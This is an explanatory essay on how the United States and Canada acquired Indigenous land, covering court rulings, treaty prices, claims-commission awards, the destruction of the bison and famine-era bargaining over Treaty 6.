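The following year, the Court heard a case brought by Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, who was able to sue. Georgia had sentenced him to four years' hard labour for living in the Cherokee Nation without the state's permission. The Court struck down the laws Georgia had imposed there and described the nations as "distinct, independent political communities", according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*.

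In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall described the discovery doctrine quite differently than he had before. He wrote that it "shut out the right of competition among those who had agreed to it" but could not cancel the rights of people who had not. The nations had made a similar argument to the American commissioners in 1793. Marshall now ridiculed the idea that a few coastal settlements had given Europeans power over people across the continent. A royal charter, he wrote, conveyed only the exclusive right to buy "such lands as the natives were willing to sell".

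Many scholars read the Cherokee cases as an attempt to protect the nations. Kades sees them as part of the same policy as *Johnson*, because they kept the states from interfering in federal business. His reading fits the outcomes well, but it does not explain why Marshall insisted so strongly that the nations could refuse to sell. If the government had respected that right, land would have become more expensive. *Worcester* protected the government's position as the only buyer, but it could also have strengthened the Cherokees' bargaining position.

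### The Treaty of New Echota

Cherokee leaders hoped the ruling would persuade the federal government to intervene against Georgia, but President Jackson did not force the state to obey it. Georgia kept distributing Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. Some Cherokees, including the prominent leaders Major Ridge and Elias Boudinot, concluded that the nation would lose the land anyway and should get what it could in return.

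In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota without the Cherokee government's approval. The treaty gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi in return for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, protested, and thousands of Cherokees signed petitions against the treaty. The Senate approved it in 1836 by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began rounding up the Cherokees who had refused to leave. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 people, perhaps a quarter of those forced out, died as a result of removal.

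The Court had just given the Cherokees its strongest statement yet of Indigenous land rights. Marshall had written that they could lose their land only by a voluntary cession, and the government found a few Cherokees willing to sign one. The rest of the nation had no other lawful buyer and no protection against Georgia, so its refusal could not prevent the loss of the land.

### From consent to congressional power

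Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 through a spending bill. Members of the House disliked funding treaties that only the Senate could approve. Existing treaties remained in force, and the government continued to negotiate land agreements, which both houses now had to approve. Spirling's finding that the change made little difference to the terms is less surprising because these negotiations continued.

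The Supreme Court made the more important change when it ruled that Congress could take land without a nation's consent. In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States had promised the Kiowas and Comanches that they would not lose any part of their shared reservation by cession unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed. This requirement would have made it much harder for a few leaders to sign for everyone, as had happened with the Cherokees.

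In 1892 American commissioners obtained an agreement from the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches to sell about 2 million acres for $2 million. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that the nations claimed almost immediately that the commissioners had defrauded them. Congress changed some of the terms, ratified the agreement in 1900 and soon opened the land to settlers. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*, he argued that the agreement was fraudulent and that the government was taking property without fair compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

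In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the three-quarters requirement could not "materially limit" the authority of Congress over the nations' property. Congress could override a treaty, and the courts would not examine its motives, as the Kansas Historical Society's *Kiowa* points out. In 1831 Marshall had compared the nations to wards but insisted that a cession must be voluntary. After *Lone Wolf*, Congress could act as their guardian and sell their land over their objections.

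In 1955 the Court ruled that the Fifth Amendment did not require the government to pay when it took land held only by Indian title. The Tee-Hit-Ton, a group of Tlingit people in Alaska, had sought compensation after the government sold timber from land they claimed. The ruling did not apply to land that Congress had recognized as belonging to a nation, for instance in a treaty.

This seems to contradict *Johnson*, in which Marshall said that the government could end Indian title only by purchase or conquest. Kades suggests that the cases are consistent if American courts could not enforce a title derived from Indigenous law, because then neither the Wabash Company nor the Tee-Hit-Ton could expect the courts' help.

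The Court also declared in its 1955 decision that the nations had lost their land to "the conquerors' will" rather than by selling it, even where they had signed treaties. Kades cites this against Felix Cohen's view that the nations had generally received a price that satisfied them. The Court itself used this history of coercion to explain why the government owed the Tee-Hit-Ton nothing.

### The doctrine today

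The Supreme Court has never overruled *Johnson*. In 2005 it cited the discovery doctrine in a case about the Oneida Indian Nation, which had bought back some of its former land in New York on the open market. The Court held that the purchases did not restore the nation's sovereignty over the land, so the Oneidas had to pay local property taxes.

The ban on unauthorized purchases also remains in federal law, and it has sometimes helped Indigenous nations. Some eastern states bought land from them without federal approval, and in the 1970s and 1980s, nations challenged many of these sales in court.

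Critics of the doctrine often trace it to fifteenth-century papal decrees that supported Portuguese and Spanish claims. In their *Joint Statement on the "Doctrine of Discovery"* (2023), two Vatican departments repudiated the doctrine and said that it had never been part of Catholic teaching. They acknowledged that the decrees "did not adequately reflect the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples", but blamed colonial powers for manipulating the decrees. They did not formally revoke them.

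The statement has no legal force in the United States. Marshall based his decision on the practice of European governments, and noted that even Spain did not rely solely on the pope's grant. The Supreme Court could abandon the doctrine by overruling its own decisions, and Congress could let Indigenous nations sell their land to anyone.

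## What was paid for the land, and what it was worth

In March 1840 the Senate asked for a list of all the land the United States had bought from Indigenous nations under its current constitution. That July, President Martin Van Buren sent the senators a War Department statement in his *Message from the President of the United States*. By the department's count, the nations had given up 442,866,370 acres for $31,331,403 in money and goods. They had also kept or received 48,684,832 acres, which officials valued at $53,757,400.

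The money and goods came to about 7 cents an acre, and adding the land brings the total to about 19 cents. Buyers of public land were then paying the government at least $1.25 an acre.

### The War Department's arithmetic

The 19-cent figure is too high because officials valued most of the land they gave in exchange at $1.25 an acre, although the government had bought much of it from other nations for almost nothing. The largest item was 15 million acres in the West for the Choctaws, which officials valued, together with some smaller tracts, at $20.75 million. In 1818 the government had paid the Quapaws $24,000 for about 50.7 million acres, and it later used land from that purchase to resettle nations from the East. At the price paid to the Quapaws, 15 million acres would have cost about $7,100.

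A simpler way to account for the exchanges is to subtract the acres the nations kept or received from the acres they gave up. That leaves 394 million acres for $31.3 million, or 8 cents an acre.

Prices varied enormously. These are some of the entries, with the dates the statement gives:

| Cession | Acres | Money and goods | Cents per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyandots, Delawares and others, 1795 | 11.8 million | $210,000 | 1.8 |
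| Osages, 1808 | 50.3 million | $60,000 | 0.1 |
| Quapaws, 1818 | 50.7 million | $24,000 | 0.05 |
| Chickasaws, 1833 | 6.4 million | $3,046,000 | 47 |
| Cherokees, 1836 | 7.9 million | $6,224,279 | 79 |
| Miamis, 1839 | 177,000 | $335,680 | 190 |

The Osage and Quapaw cessions in the table, and another by the Osages and Kaws in 1825, made up 42 percent of the acreage but brought in only about 1 percent of the money. Without them, the average price rises to 12 cents an acre.

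The highest prices in the table came after 1830, when, according to Spirling, treaties had already become harsher. The approach of settlers could explain both trends, because it made land more valuable and nations less able to refuse to sell. A nation could then get more money per acre but a smaller share of what the land was worth.

The Chickasaws were promised nearly seven times the average price because the government had agreed to sell their land and pay them the net proceeds, which it estimated at $3 million. This arrangement was close to the auction system that Kades thinks the government could have used everywhere.

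Officials could not complete every entry. Two treaties with the Ottawas and Chippewas promised merchandise without saying how much. In 1819 the Cherokees received an acre in Arkansas for every acre they gave up, along with other benefits that the department could no longer value. The average price is too low because it leaves out these payments. The department also did not know how much land the Florida nations had ceded for $106,000, and it could not measure the Pawnee cession because the treaty did not clearly define the boundaries. Counting the money without the land pushes the average too high.

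Some acreages are also doubtful. The statement lists 345,600 acres for the Chickasaw cession of 1805, but Chickasaw.tv gives the figure as 2.25 million. Other land appears twice because a nation received it in one treaty and ceded it in another. The Kickapoos, for instance, received 2,048,000 acres in 1819 and ceded the same amount in 1833.

More importantly, the statement mostly counts what treaties promised. It values the Treaty of Mount Dexter at $108,000, which equals the $48,000 for debts and damages plus twenty years of the Choctaws' $3,000 annuity. The total is the same whether a nation received its annuities for twenty years or for five.

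### Why $1.25 is too high a standard

For $1.25, a buyer got a surveyed acre of their choice with a secure title. The government paid for the survey and the land office, and often waited many years for a buyer. Some land did not sell at the minimum price. An act in force in 1866 allowed the government to reduce the price to as little as 12.5 cents an acre, according to the record of a later lawsuit, *Choctaw v. United States*.

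A hypothetical example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a quarter of the land never sells, surveying and selling cost 10 cents per acre acquired, and the government waits 20 years for its money when the interest rate is 6 percent.

| | Value per acre |
|---|---|
| Minimum price | $1.25 |
| Allowing for the quarter that never sells | $0.94 |
| After the costs of surveying and selling | $0.84 |
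| After discounting for a 20-year wait | $0.26 |

The last step divides 84 cents by 1.06²⁰, or about 3.2, which gives 26 cents, the amount that would grow to 84 cents in 20 years at 6 percent interest. In this example, costs and delay explain about five-sixths of the gap between 7 cents and $1.25. But 26 cents is almost four times the 7 cents the nations received in money and goods.

The land is worth 47 cents an acre if the wait is 10 years, but only 8 cents if it is 40. Delay could therefore explain nearly the whole gap if the government typically waited 40 years. That assumption may be reasonable for some of the huge western cessions, but not for the Cherokees' land in Georgia, which the state was giving to its citizens before the Cherokees had left.

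Sales of unsurveyed or unselected land would be a better guide to its value than the official minimum price. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states public land to sell to fund colleges, and eastern states received vouchers for land in the West. Pulitzer Center's *Land-Grab Universities* (2020), an investigation of these grants, reports that Brown University sold its vouchers in 1866 for 42 cents an acre. By then settlers could get free farms under the Homestead Act, which probably held the price down. Even so, Brown received more than ten times what the government had paid the 20 nations that once held the land.

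Across all the grants, the government had paid the nations less than $400,000 for about 10.7 million acres, or under 4 cents an acre. It had paid nothing for more than a quarter of the parcels. By the early twentieth century, the colleges had raised $17.7 million from the land.

### Who should get the value that settlers added?

Part of that $17.7 million came from the farms, towns and railways that settlers had built since the cessions, which made the land around them more valuable, sometimes very quickly. A Senate committee valued the tract at issue in *Choctaw v. United States*, in what is now western Oklahoma, at $10 million when the government obtained it in 1866. By 1892 the estimate was more than $40 million.

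A nation with a secure right to refuse to sell could have kept the tract until 1892, or leased it out in the meantime, and profited as landowners ordinarily do when other people build a town next to their land. The increase in value was therefore part of what nations lost when they could not safely refuse. The 1892 valuation is relevant to that loss, though it would be an unfair test of whether the buyer paid the going rate in 1866.

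Delay and later settlement cannot explain the low price the Dakota received. The treaties of 1851 promised them 12 or 13 cents an acre, but *Land-Grab Universities* calculates that they were paid less than 2.4 cents. Minnesota chose about 145 square miles of their land for its university and raised nearly $580,000 from it, or about $6.25 an acre. Even if none of that money had arrived until 1901, fifty years after the treaties, it would have been worth 34 cents an acre in 1851 at 6 percent interest, about fourteen times what the Dakota got. The state chose valuable parcels, so the ratio for the whole cession would be lower.

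### Felix Cohen's figures

For decades, scholars relied on two numbers from the lawyer Felix Cohen for the total price of Indigenous land. In a 1947 law review article, Cohen wrote that the United States had paid somewhat more than $800 million for all of it. He also wrote that the nations of the Louisiana Territory had been paid over twenty times the $15 million that France received, which would be more than $300 million.

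The historian Robert Lee (2017), in *Accounting for Conquest*, went through Cohen's papers and found no calculation behind either number. A draft speech from January 1945 put the national total at more than $1 billion. In March, Cohen told a congressional committee that he had not tried to work out the total, but guessed that it was between $500 million and $1 billion. In a magazine article the next year, he gave a "conservative estimate" of $800 million. He reused that figure in the law review, where it looked like the result of research. Anderson and McChesney were among the many scholars who later cited Cohen's work.

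Cohen was campaigning for a commission to hear the nations' claims against the government. A large total of past payments suggested that paying for Indigenous land was an American tradition, and that the commission would cost little because little remained to be paid. Cohen admitted privately that the magazine article had overstated how high the treaties' standards were.

Lee's research suggests that the $300 million figure was too high when Cohen published it. Lee found about $188 million in original payments for land in the Louisiana Territory and $17 million in awards from the Court of Claims, the federal court that heard such cases before the commission existed. These add up to about $205 million.

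### How the Indian Claims Commission valued land

Congress created the Indian Claims Commission in 1946, and it operated until 1978. To win a land claim, a nation had to show that it was an identifiable group and had been the only occupant of the area. The commission then used a simple formula:

Award = market value when the nation lost the land − earlier payments − allowable deductions

Valuing the land at the time of its loss excluded any value that settlers added later. It also required some guesswork, because the government had been the only lawful buyer and there had been no open market.

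In 1804 William Henry Harrison pressed a delegation of Sac and Fox leaders into ceding 3.6 million acres on both sides of the Mississippi. They received $2,234.50 in goods and a promise of $1,000 worth more each year. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase*, Lee's shorter account of the same research, reports that in 1973 the Indian Claims Commission found that the nations had received half a cent an acre and that their land west of the river had been worth 60 cents an acre. The commission awarded them the difference for that land, $1,969,585.

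The Poncas had done much better, but still received about a fifth of what their land was worth. They ceded more than 2 million acres in 1858. The commission counted $455,500 in payments for the land and awarded them another $1,878,500.

The commission usually added no interest, so the Sac and Fox received 1804 prices for their land in 1973, when a dollar bought much less. Simple interest at 5 percent for 169 years would have raised their award to about $18.6 million. Slate calculates that compound interest at about 6.2 percent a year, the rate used in a 1992 settlement with the Standing Rock Sioux, would have raised it to over $51 billion. Compounding over such a long period can produce widely different figures depending on the rate, so $51 billion is not a realistic estimate of the debt. Zero interest was also unrealistic, since the government had promised the Dakota 5 percent on money it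 held for them.

Deductions could reduce an award further. In 1874 a presidential order took more than 12 million acres in Montana from the Blackfeet and three other nations without payment. In 1935 the Court of Claims valued the land at 50 cents an acre, or $6.1 million. It then subtracted $5.5 million that the government had spent on these nations, including the salaries of federal agents and police and more than $250,000 for sending children to boarding schools. The nations received $622,466, about 5 cents an acre.

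The government had presumably spent some of this money on things the nations wanted, but the nations had not agreed to exchange their land for boarding schools. A private citizen who seized a farm could not deduct the cost of guarding it from what he owed the owner. The commission later barred most deductions for spending unrelated to the claim, though it still subtracted payments for the land itself.

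### Lee's total for the Louisiana Purchase

To find possible deductions from court awards, the government had to work out what it had spent on each nation. In 1924 it set up a special unit to search through old accounts, some of which had become brittle. One case, brought by the Sioux, took seven years and involved 600,000 vouchers. The auditors were trying to reduce the awards, but Lee could also use their reports to see what the government had paid for land, rather than what treaties had promised.

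Lee identified 222 cessions within the Louisiana Purchase between 1804 and 1970 and added up the payments for them through 2012. For the original payments, he relied first on the commission's findings and later settlements, then on Court of Claims decisions, then on the auditors' reports. For cessions that had never gone to court, he used treaties, laws and other official records. He also used the smallest plausible boundaries for the purchase. These choices tend to make the total too low. For the Sac and Fox cession, for example, he counted the $20,000 accepted by the commission, although the auditors had found $130,687 in payments.

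| Type of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original payments | $188 million |
| Court of Claims awards, 20 cases | $17 million |
| Indian Claims Commission awards, 106 cases | $372 million |
| Cases and settlements over money the government held in trust | $262 million |
| Other settlements, 1992–2011 | almost $1.8 billion |
| Total | over $2.6 billion |

More than nine-tenths of the total came from awards and settlements, mostly long after the nations had lost the land. The fourteen settlements between 1992 and 2011 account for about two-thirds of the total but cover less than 1 percent of the area. They were larger mainly because they included interest or the value of natural resources.

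In the $2.6 billion total, a dollar paid in 1808 counts the same as one paid in 2011, which overstates the importance of the recent settlements. Lee's total in 2012 dollars is $8.5 billion, including $3.9 billion from the original payments. Adjusting for inflation does not account for the years the nations waited to be paid.

Lee calculates that the original payments averaged 31.3 cents an acre, but the median was 3.4 cents. He concludes that the United States drastically underpaid, and that the Louisiana Purchase was cheap "because of how little it paid Indians" rather than because of the low price it paid France, about 2.9 cents an acre for preemption.

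Cases like those of the Sac and Fox and the Poncas are stronger evidence of underpayment than the $2.6 billion total, which might have been a fair price for poorer land. In these cases, the commission compared the payment with the land's value. It generally assessed what the land would have sold for when the nation lost it, which avoids the main problem with the $1.25 comparison. These cases may not be typical, however, because only 58 percent of the 550 claims the commission completed led to awards.

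Few historians had used financial records in this way. Lee points to one exception, the geographer David J. Wishart's 1990 study of payments to nations on the central and northern Great Plains.

### The cost of removing the Cherokees

The Cherokees received one of the highest prices listed in the War Department's statement for a large cession. According to National Geographic, their chief, John Ross, had asked for $20 million, or about $2.54 for each acre the department counted. That was four times the money promised in the Treaty of New Echota.

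In *The price of Cherokee removal* (2012), the economists Matthew Gregg and David M. Wishart (not the geographer) estimated what removal cost everyone involved. They found that the Cherokees' largest loss was the part of their eastern land's value that the government had not paid for, followed by the farm output they lost because of the move. So even at a price far above the average, the Cherokees received much less than their land was worth. Relative to a year's national income, removal cost them more than any major war has cost Americans.

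Gregg and Wishart also estimate that removal caused considerably fewer deaths than the usual figure of 4,000. The lower figure does not change their conclusion that the land was the largest economic loss, but a financial account is a poor measure of the deaths.

American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total cost. Georgians who won Cherokee land in the state's lottery therefore gained from a policy that other people largely paid for. Anderson and McChesney's model predicts that settlers will be more willing to use force under these conditions.

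### What the price did not cover

Even a nation that received the full market price for its land could not buy back the sovereignty it had lost with it. With enough money, it could buy the same number of acres elsewhere, but it would own them under American law, as the Oneidas did when they bought back land in New York.

Market prices also leave out the effect of a sale on later bargains. After the village lost the land where it gathered its materials, the hunter in the earlier example had to work 12 more days for each kettle. A fair payment for that land would have covered those 12 days for every kettle the hunter would ever need, as well as the worse terms the village would face in every other trade, including its next land sale.

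How much an acre matters to a nation also depends on how much other land the nation has. Giving up a distant hunting ground might do little harm if the nation keeps its fields and other hunting grounds, but giving up the last of its fields could leave it unable to feed itself, even if an appraiser valued both tracts the same per acre. Some losses have no acceptable price. The Sioux, for example, have refused a court award for the Black Hills because they want the land back.

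Money paid in instalments was also a poor substitute for land to fall back on. In 1857 the Pawnees ceded nearly 10 million acres in what is now Nebraska and South Dakota, and the United States still pays them $30,000 a year for the land. The annuity is permanent, but rising prices have reduced its value, while the land has continued to produce crops.

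## The destruction of the bison and treaties signed in hunger

Many nations on the Great Plains relied on bison for food, clothing, tents and tools. In 1870 millions of bison still lived there, but by the late 1880s fewer than a hundred remained in the wild. Without the herds, a nation that refused to cede its land or move to a reservation could starve.

Settlers took more than a century to eliminate the bison east of the Mississippi River, mostly by hunting them for food and turning their range into farms. On the Plains, farms covered less than 1 percent of the land in 1860. In *Buffalo Hunt*, the economist M. Scott Taylor (2011) estimates that 10 to 15 million bison lived there around 1865 and attributes their sudden destruction to a change in the European leather industry.

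### Tanning, hide prices and open access

Before 1870, commercial hunters could sell a bison's thick winter coat as a robe, but coats from warmer months or from the southern Plains were worth almost nothing. The meat was expensive to transport and spoiled quickly. Nobody had a cheap way to turn the hides into leather.

In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn bison hides into useful leather. The London *Times* reported in August 1872 that New York tanners had failed to soften some bison hides, but that English buyers had readily taken several bales and ordered 10,000 more. Manufacturers used the leather for boot soles and for belts that drove factory machinery. George Brown, who hunted bison for meat in Kansas, recalled that other hunters advised him in May 1871 to take the hides and leave the meat. When he asked what to do with the hides, they gave him the name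 of a dealer.

In Taylor's model, what a hunter earns depends on three things:

Hunter's earnings = price of a hide × hunter's skill × number of bison

People hunt if they can earn more that way than in another job. When hides suddenly became valuable, many people started hunting. As the herd shrank, the less skilled hunters gave up, but the best could still make a living from a much smaller herd.

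Taylor estimates that a good crew of four could take 1,500 hides a month, worth about $4,500. The four might have earned $200 between them in other jobs. Leaving out the cost of wagons and ammunition, hunting would have paid better until the crew's kill fell to 67 animals a month. If the kill fell in proportion to the herd, that would have happened only after about 96 percent of the bison were dead.

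Bison leather competed with cattle leather from around the world, and even in the peak year bison made up only 3 or 4 percent of world hide exports. The general price of hides stayed between about $3 and $4 from 1871 to 1885. If hunters had sold only to a local market, the flood of hides would probably have lowered the price and slowed the killing. Prices also did not rise sharply as the bison ran out, so they did not signal scarcity.

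The hunters also had open access, so anyone could kill as many bison as they liked. As on Hudson Bay, a hunter who spared an animal was probably leaving it for someone else. Under common ownership, by contrast, a group shares a resource and can keep outsiders away. Recent anthropological work finds that bison nations had well-defined ownership of hunting grounds, but they could not enforce it against thousands of armed newcomers.

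### Counting the hides

Nobody recorded how many bison the hunters killed. Army colonel Richard Dodge asked three railway companies how many hides they had carried, but only one sent figures. He multiplied its numbers by three to cover the other two, then adjusted them for wasted animals. For 1872, for example, he assumed that hunters killed three bison for every hide shipped. His total for 1872 to 1874 was a little over three million.

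Taylor used trade records instead. He started with all American hide exports and subtracted an estimate of the cattle hides. To make that estimate, he assumed that no bison hides were exported in 1870, before the trade began, or in 1886, after it ended, and that the share of cattle hides sent abroad changed steadily in between. This left about six million bison hides exported between 1871 and 1883, which would have required killing almost nine million animals. Exports exceeded one million in 1875 alone, while bison on the Plains could have sustained a kill of at most about 750,000 a year.

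These totals depend heavily on the estimate for cattle, so Taylor checked them against British and French import records. From 1872 to 1879, the American share of raw hides entering the two countries was almost 5 percentage points higher than in other years, when it was close to zero. A general boom in European demand should have increased imports from other countries too. The higher American share is good evidence of a large export trade in bison hides, even if the figure of six million is only approximate.

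### Did the US government want the bison gone?

Historians have often blamed the US Army for the slaughter. David Smits argued in 1994 that the army had an explicit policy of exterminating the bison, and he collected many accounts of soldiers killing them wastefully. Taylor replies that nobody has found an order to eliminate the herds, and that these accounts describe soldiers killing tens or hundreds of animals at a time, not hundreds of thousands.

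The evidence that officials welcomed the slaughter is much better. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in 1873 that he would "not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Indigenous people depend on farming sooner. He refused to keep hide hunters out of Sioux land. In June 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed only Indigenous hunters to kill female bison on federal land, but President Ulysses Grant let it die unsigned.

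The government did limit hunting elsewhere, capping the catch on Alaska's Pribilof Islands at 100,000 seals a year. Policing the Plains would have been much harder, but Taylor suggests a tax on hides at the ports could have worked equally well, since hunters sold mostly to foreign buyers. He concedes that Congress was busy with other crises and knew little about the scale of the killing.

Taylor blames the slaughter on European demand and American "policy failure". Calling the policy a failure assumes that the government should have wanted to protect the bison, but Delano plainly did not want to. The government had also promised to protect some of the hunting grounds. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones point out in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (2022) that several Plains nations signed treaties in the late 1860s that gave up large areas in return for payments and an exclusive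 right to hunt the herds. Where such promises applied, hunters had open access only because officials did not enforce the treaties.

The two explanations differ mainly on who killed the bison, and Taylor's evidence for the hide hunters is stronger. Feir and colleagues suggest that soldiers may have killed many northern bison without selling the hides, which would explain why exports from the north were so low. But Taylor estimates that hunters exported about a million northern hides, and the naturalist William Hornaday put the total killed in the north at under 1.5 million. By these estimates, soldiers could have killed only a limited number of additional bison.

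The army mattered more in the north because it made the range safe for hide hunters. The hunters had destroyed the southern herd by 1879, but fear of the Sioux kept most of them out of the north until the army had defeated that nation.

### What happened to the bison nations

To measure the effects on Indigenous people, Feir and colleagues compared nations that had relied heavily on bison and lost them quickly with nations that had never relied on bison. A nation belonged to the first group if its territory overlapped the area where bison still lived in 1870 and anthropological records listed bison among its main foods. The second condition excluded the Mandans, who lived among the herds in what is now North Dakota but mostly farmed. Nearly 24 nations met both conditions, according to Clark (2023), in *Buffalo slaughter left lasting impact on Indigenous peoples, economics study finds*.

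They used height as a sign of childhood nutrition and health. Around the 1890s, a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas had measured about 15,000 Indigenous people of different ages. Among those born before 1870, people from the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than people from the comparison nations. Almost all of this advantage had disappeared among people born after 1886, by which time even stored bison meat had run out.

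Many children died, and if they would have been unusually short, the survivors' heights understate the damage. Feir and colleagues calculate that the loss of height could have been from 1.8 to 4 centimetres if the people who died would have been fairly short for their group.

The published version of *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* reports that child mortality in the early twentieth century was 16 percentage points higher in bison nations than in the comparison nations. Men were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. Income per person has been about 25 percent lower since the mid-twentieth century, or roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars.

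The height results are more convincing causal evidence because they compare the same nations before and after the slaughter. The income results compare different nations, which may have differed in other ways. But the income gap persisted when Feir and colleagues accounted for farmland quality, the Dust Bowl, self-government and the division of reservations under the Dawes Act.

These nations did not recover, in part because government agents discouraged people from leaving reservations to look for work and supported farming more than other ways of making a living. Borrowing was also difficult. Feir and colleagues found that bison nations closer to a bank in 1870 later had higher incomes than those farther away, even after accounting for their distance from a city.

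In a sample of 52 nations from 1915 to 1920, those that had relied on bison were more likely than other nations to get income from selling or leasing their remaining land, and from government rations.

### The bargaining over Treaty 6

In Canada, hunting for food and trade destroyed the smaller bison herd by 1879, before American hide hunters had moved north to Montana. From the 1820s, the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European ancestry, organized large hunts from the Red River, near present-day Winnipeg. They and other Indigenous hunters sold robes and supplied the Hudson's Bay Company with pemmican, a long-lasting mixture of dried meat, fat and fruit. In the 1860s the company needed more than 100 tons of pemmican a year.

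Between 1871 and 1921 Canada signed eleven numbered treaties with Indigenous nations. Treaty 6 covered a large part of what is now central Saskatchewan and Alberta. When negotiations began at Fort Carlton in August 1876, the Cree could still hunt bison but had good reason to think they would soon be unable to.

The Cree hired their own interpreter, Peter Erasmus, who later described a council they held without the government's negotiators. Two leading chiefs, Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop, argued that the bison would soon be gone and that their people needed help to start farming. Another Cree leader, Poundmaker, objected that their land was not "a piece of pemmican" for the government to cut up and hand back to them in small pieces.

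Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop then gave the government a list of demands. The chief negotiator, Alexander Morris, said Canada could not take charge of people's everyday lives but accepted that it should help in a great calamity. According to the Indigenous newspaper Eagle Feather News, the treaty's promise of help during "any pestilence" or "a general famine" came from the chiefs' list, not from the government.

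They also won more farm animals and supplies than in other treaties, and a promise to keep a medicine chest for each band, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Treaty 6*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty 6* explains that Morris knew he was offering more than the government wanted, but thought it necessary to get an agreement. His superiors harshly criticized him for it, Parks Canada's *Treaty 6* notes.

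The official text in Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaty Texts* (1964) dates the signings near Fort Carlton to August 23 and 28 and the one near Fort Pitt to September 9. Under the famine clause, the Queen would send help "on being satisfied and certified thereof by her Indian Agent or Agents", and a senior official would decide how much was necessary. The government that had promised the Cree food, and would have to pay for it, would therefore also judge whether they were hungry enough to receive it.

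### Food for those who signed

Big Bear, a Cree chief whose people hunted around Fort Pitt, did not sign the 1876 treaty. He wanted better terms, and he wanted to see whether the government kept its promises before he signed. He could wait as long as there were bison to hunt.

By 1879 almost no bison were left. In a 1983 study of Canada's treatment of the Plains Cree, the historian John Tobias writes that Edgar Dewdney, the government's new Indian commissioner, gave rations only to bands that had accepted a treaty. Lucky Man and Little Pine, two chiefs who had stayed out, signed that year. Big Bear held out until December 1882, when his people were starving and officials had cut off their food at Fort Walsh, a police post near the American border. He signed an adhesion, which joined him to the treaty that other chiefs had already negotiated.

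Signing a treaty did not guarantee enough food. The historian James Daschuk argues in *Clearing the Plains* (2013) that the government also used rations to move bands onto reserves and away from the route of the planned Pacific railway. He describes food spoiling in government storehouses while people nearby went hungry, and blames malnutrition for the spread of tuberculosis. Canada's prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told Parliament in 1882 that his agents were reducing costs "by refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation".

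Macdonald's defenders point out that he was answering opposition politicians who thought he was spending too much on food. One defender, the lawyer Greg Piasetzki, argues that federal relief saved many lives. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that the government simply wanted people to die, but a weaker answer to Daschuk's main argument, because a government can feed thousands of people and still use food to control where they live.

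Historians also disagree about how much of the population loss on the Plains came before the famine. An early estimate put the decline between 1774 and 1839 at 50 to 60 percent, but Carlos and Lewis later estimated about 20 percent. According to Feir and colleagues, Daschuk and other historians place much of the decline after the bison had gone, when hunger made people more vulnerable to disease. If they are right, government decisions about food could have affected many more lives.

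### When signing is better than starving

A band that signed to get food was probably better off than it would have been without food, and Canada gained a clearer claim to the land and a lower risk of war. These benefits do not show that the band was free to refuse.

In an invented example, a band values its life hunting bison at 80 and life under a treaty at 50, so it refuses to sign. Then the bison disappear, and the value of life without the treaty falls to 10. The band now gains 40 by signing, although the treaty's terms have not changed, but it is still 30 worse off than when it had bison to hunt. As in the kettle example, the gain is larger only because the alternative is worse. Big Bear likewise faced the same written terms in 1882 as in 1876.

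If the government then offered food to every hungry band, whether or not it had signed, the value of refusing might rise from 10 to 45. The band might still choose the treaty, but it could wait longer and ask for more. The government kept the value of refusing at 10 by giving food only to those who signed.

Canada had not promised food to bands outside the treaty, so withholding it from Big Bear's people did not break the famine clause. But the government already claimed authority over the land where they were starving, and it had food nearby. Dewdney's rule required them to give up their claim to land before they could get that food.

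### Why some treaties had better terms

Treaties 1, 2 and 5 set aside 160 acres of reserve land for a family of five, while Treaties 3, 4, 6 and 7 set aside 640. The Ojibwe who signed Treaty 3 in 1873 had turned down earlier offers. They had some power to hold out for more because Canada needed a safe route west through their country and they could still live without a treaty.

In *The Determinants and Impacts of Historical Treaty-Making in Canada*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023) found that nations whose territory lost its bison between 1870 and 1889 were much more likely to sign a treaty. In each of those years, a nation whose whole territory lost its bison was about 2.4 percentage points more likely to sign than one whose territory lost none. Nations that lost their bison gradually before 1870 were less likely to sign, which suggests that the sudden loss mattered more than living in bison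 country.

Their results for the treaties' terms are less clear. They expected a sudden loss of bison to produce worse terms by weakening a nation's bargaining position. But they measured the tone of the wording and found that treaties with nations that had suddenly lost their bison sounded more positive. Tone may be a poor guide to the terms. Words such as "famine" and "pestilence" sound negative, but in Treaty 6 they were part of a promise that the Cree had fought to include.

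Better treaty terms also helped a nation only if it could use them. *How Institutions and Bargaining Power shaped Indigenous Economies and Agriculture* (Ayesh, Hisam and Lorenz, 2025) studied the treaties of the 1870s and found that clauses protecting food supplies led to more modern local economies. But it found no substantial and reliable economic gains from the better bargains. It attributes this to the nations' weak overall bargaining power. The government regulated trade outside the reserves, so even a nation that had won more farm equipment could not freely sell what it grew.

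Communities covered by historical treaties still have lower incomes than Indigenous communities without them. Feir and colleagues compared neighbouring communities in the 2016 census and estimated a gap of about $7,000 a year per person. The estimate does not show that the original terms alone caused the gap, which has grown since 1982, when Canada's new constitution strengthened Indigenous property rights on land that nations had never ceded. They think this legal change is the most likely explanation, because nations that had not signed could still claim their land when Canadian law began to give those claims more weight.

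## Rations and the Black Hills cession of 1876

The United States also used food to obtain land. In August 1876 Congress decided to stop feeding the Sioux, a group of related peoples that includes the Dakota of Minnesota, unless they gave up the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota. Six months later it passed a law taking the hills. Courts reviewed the case several times in the twentieth century, and their opinions quote much of what officials wrote at the time.

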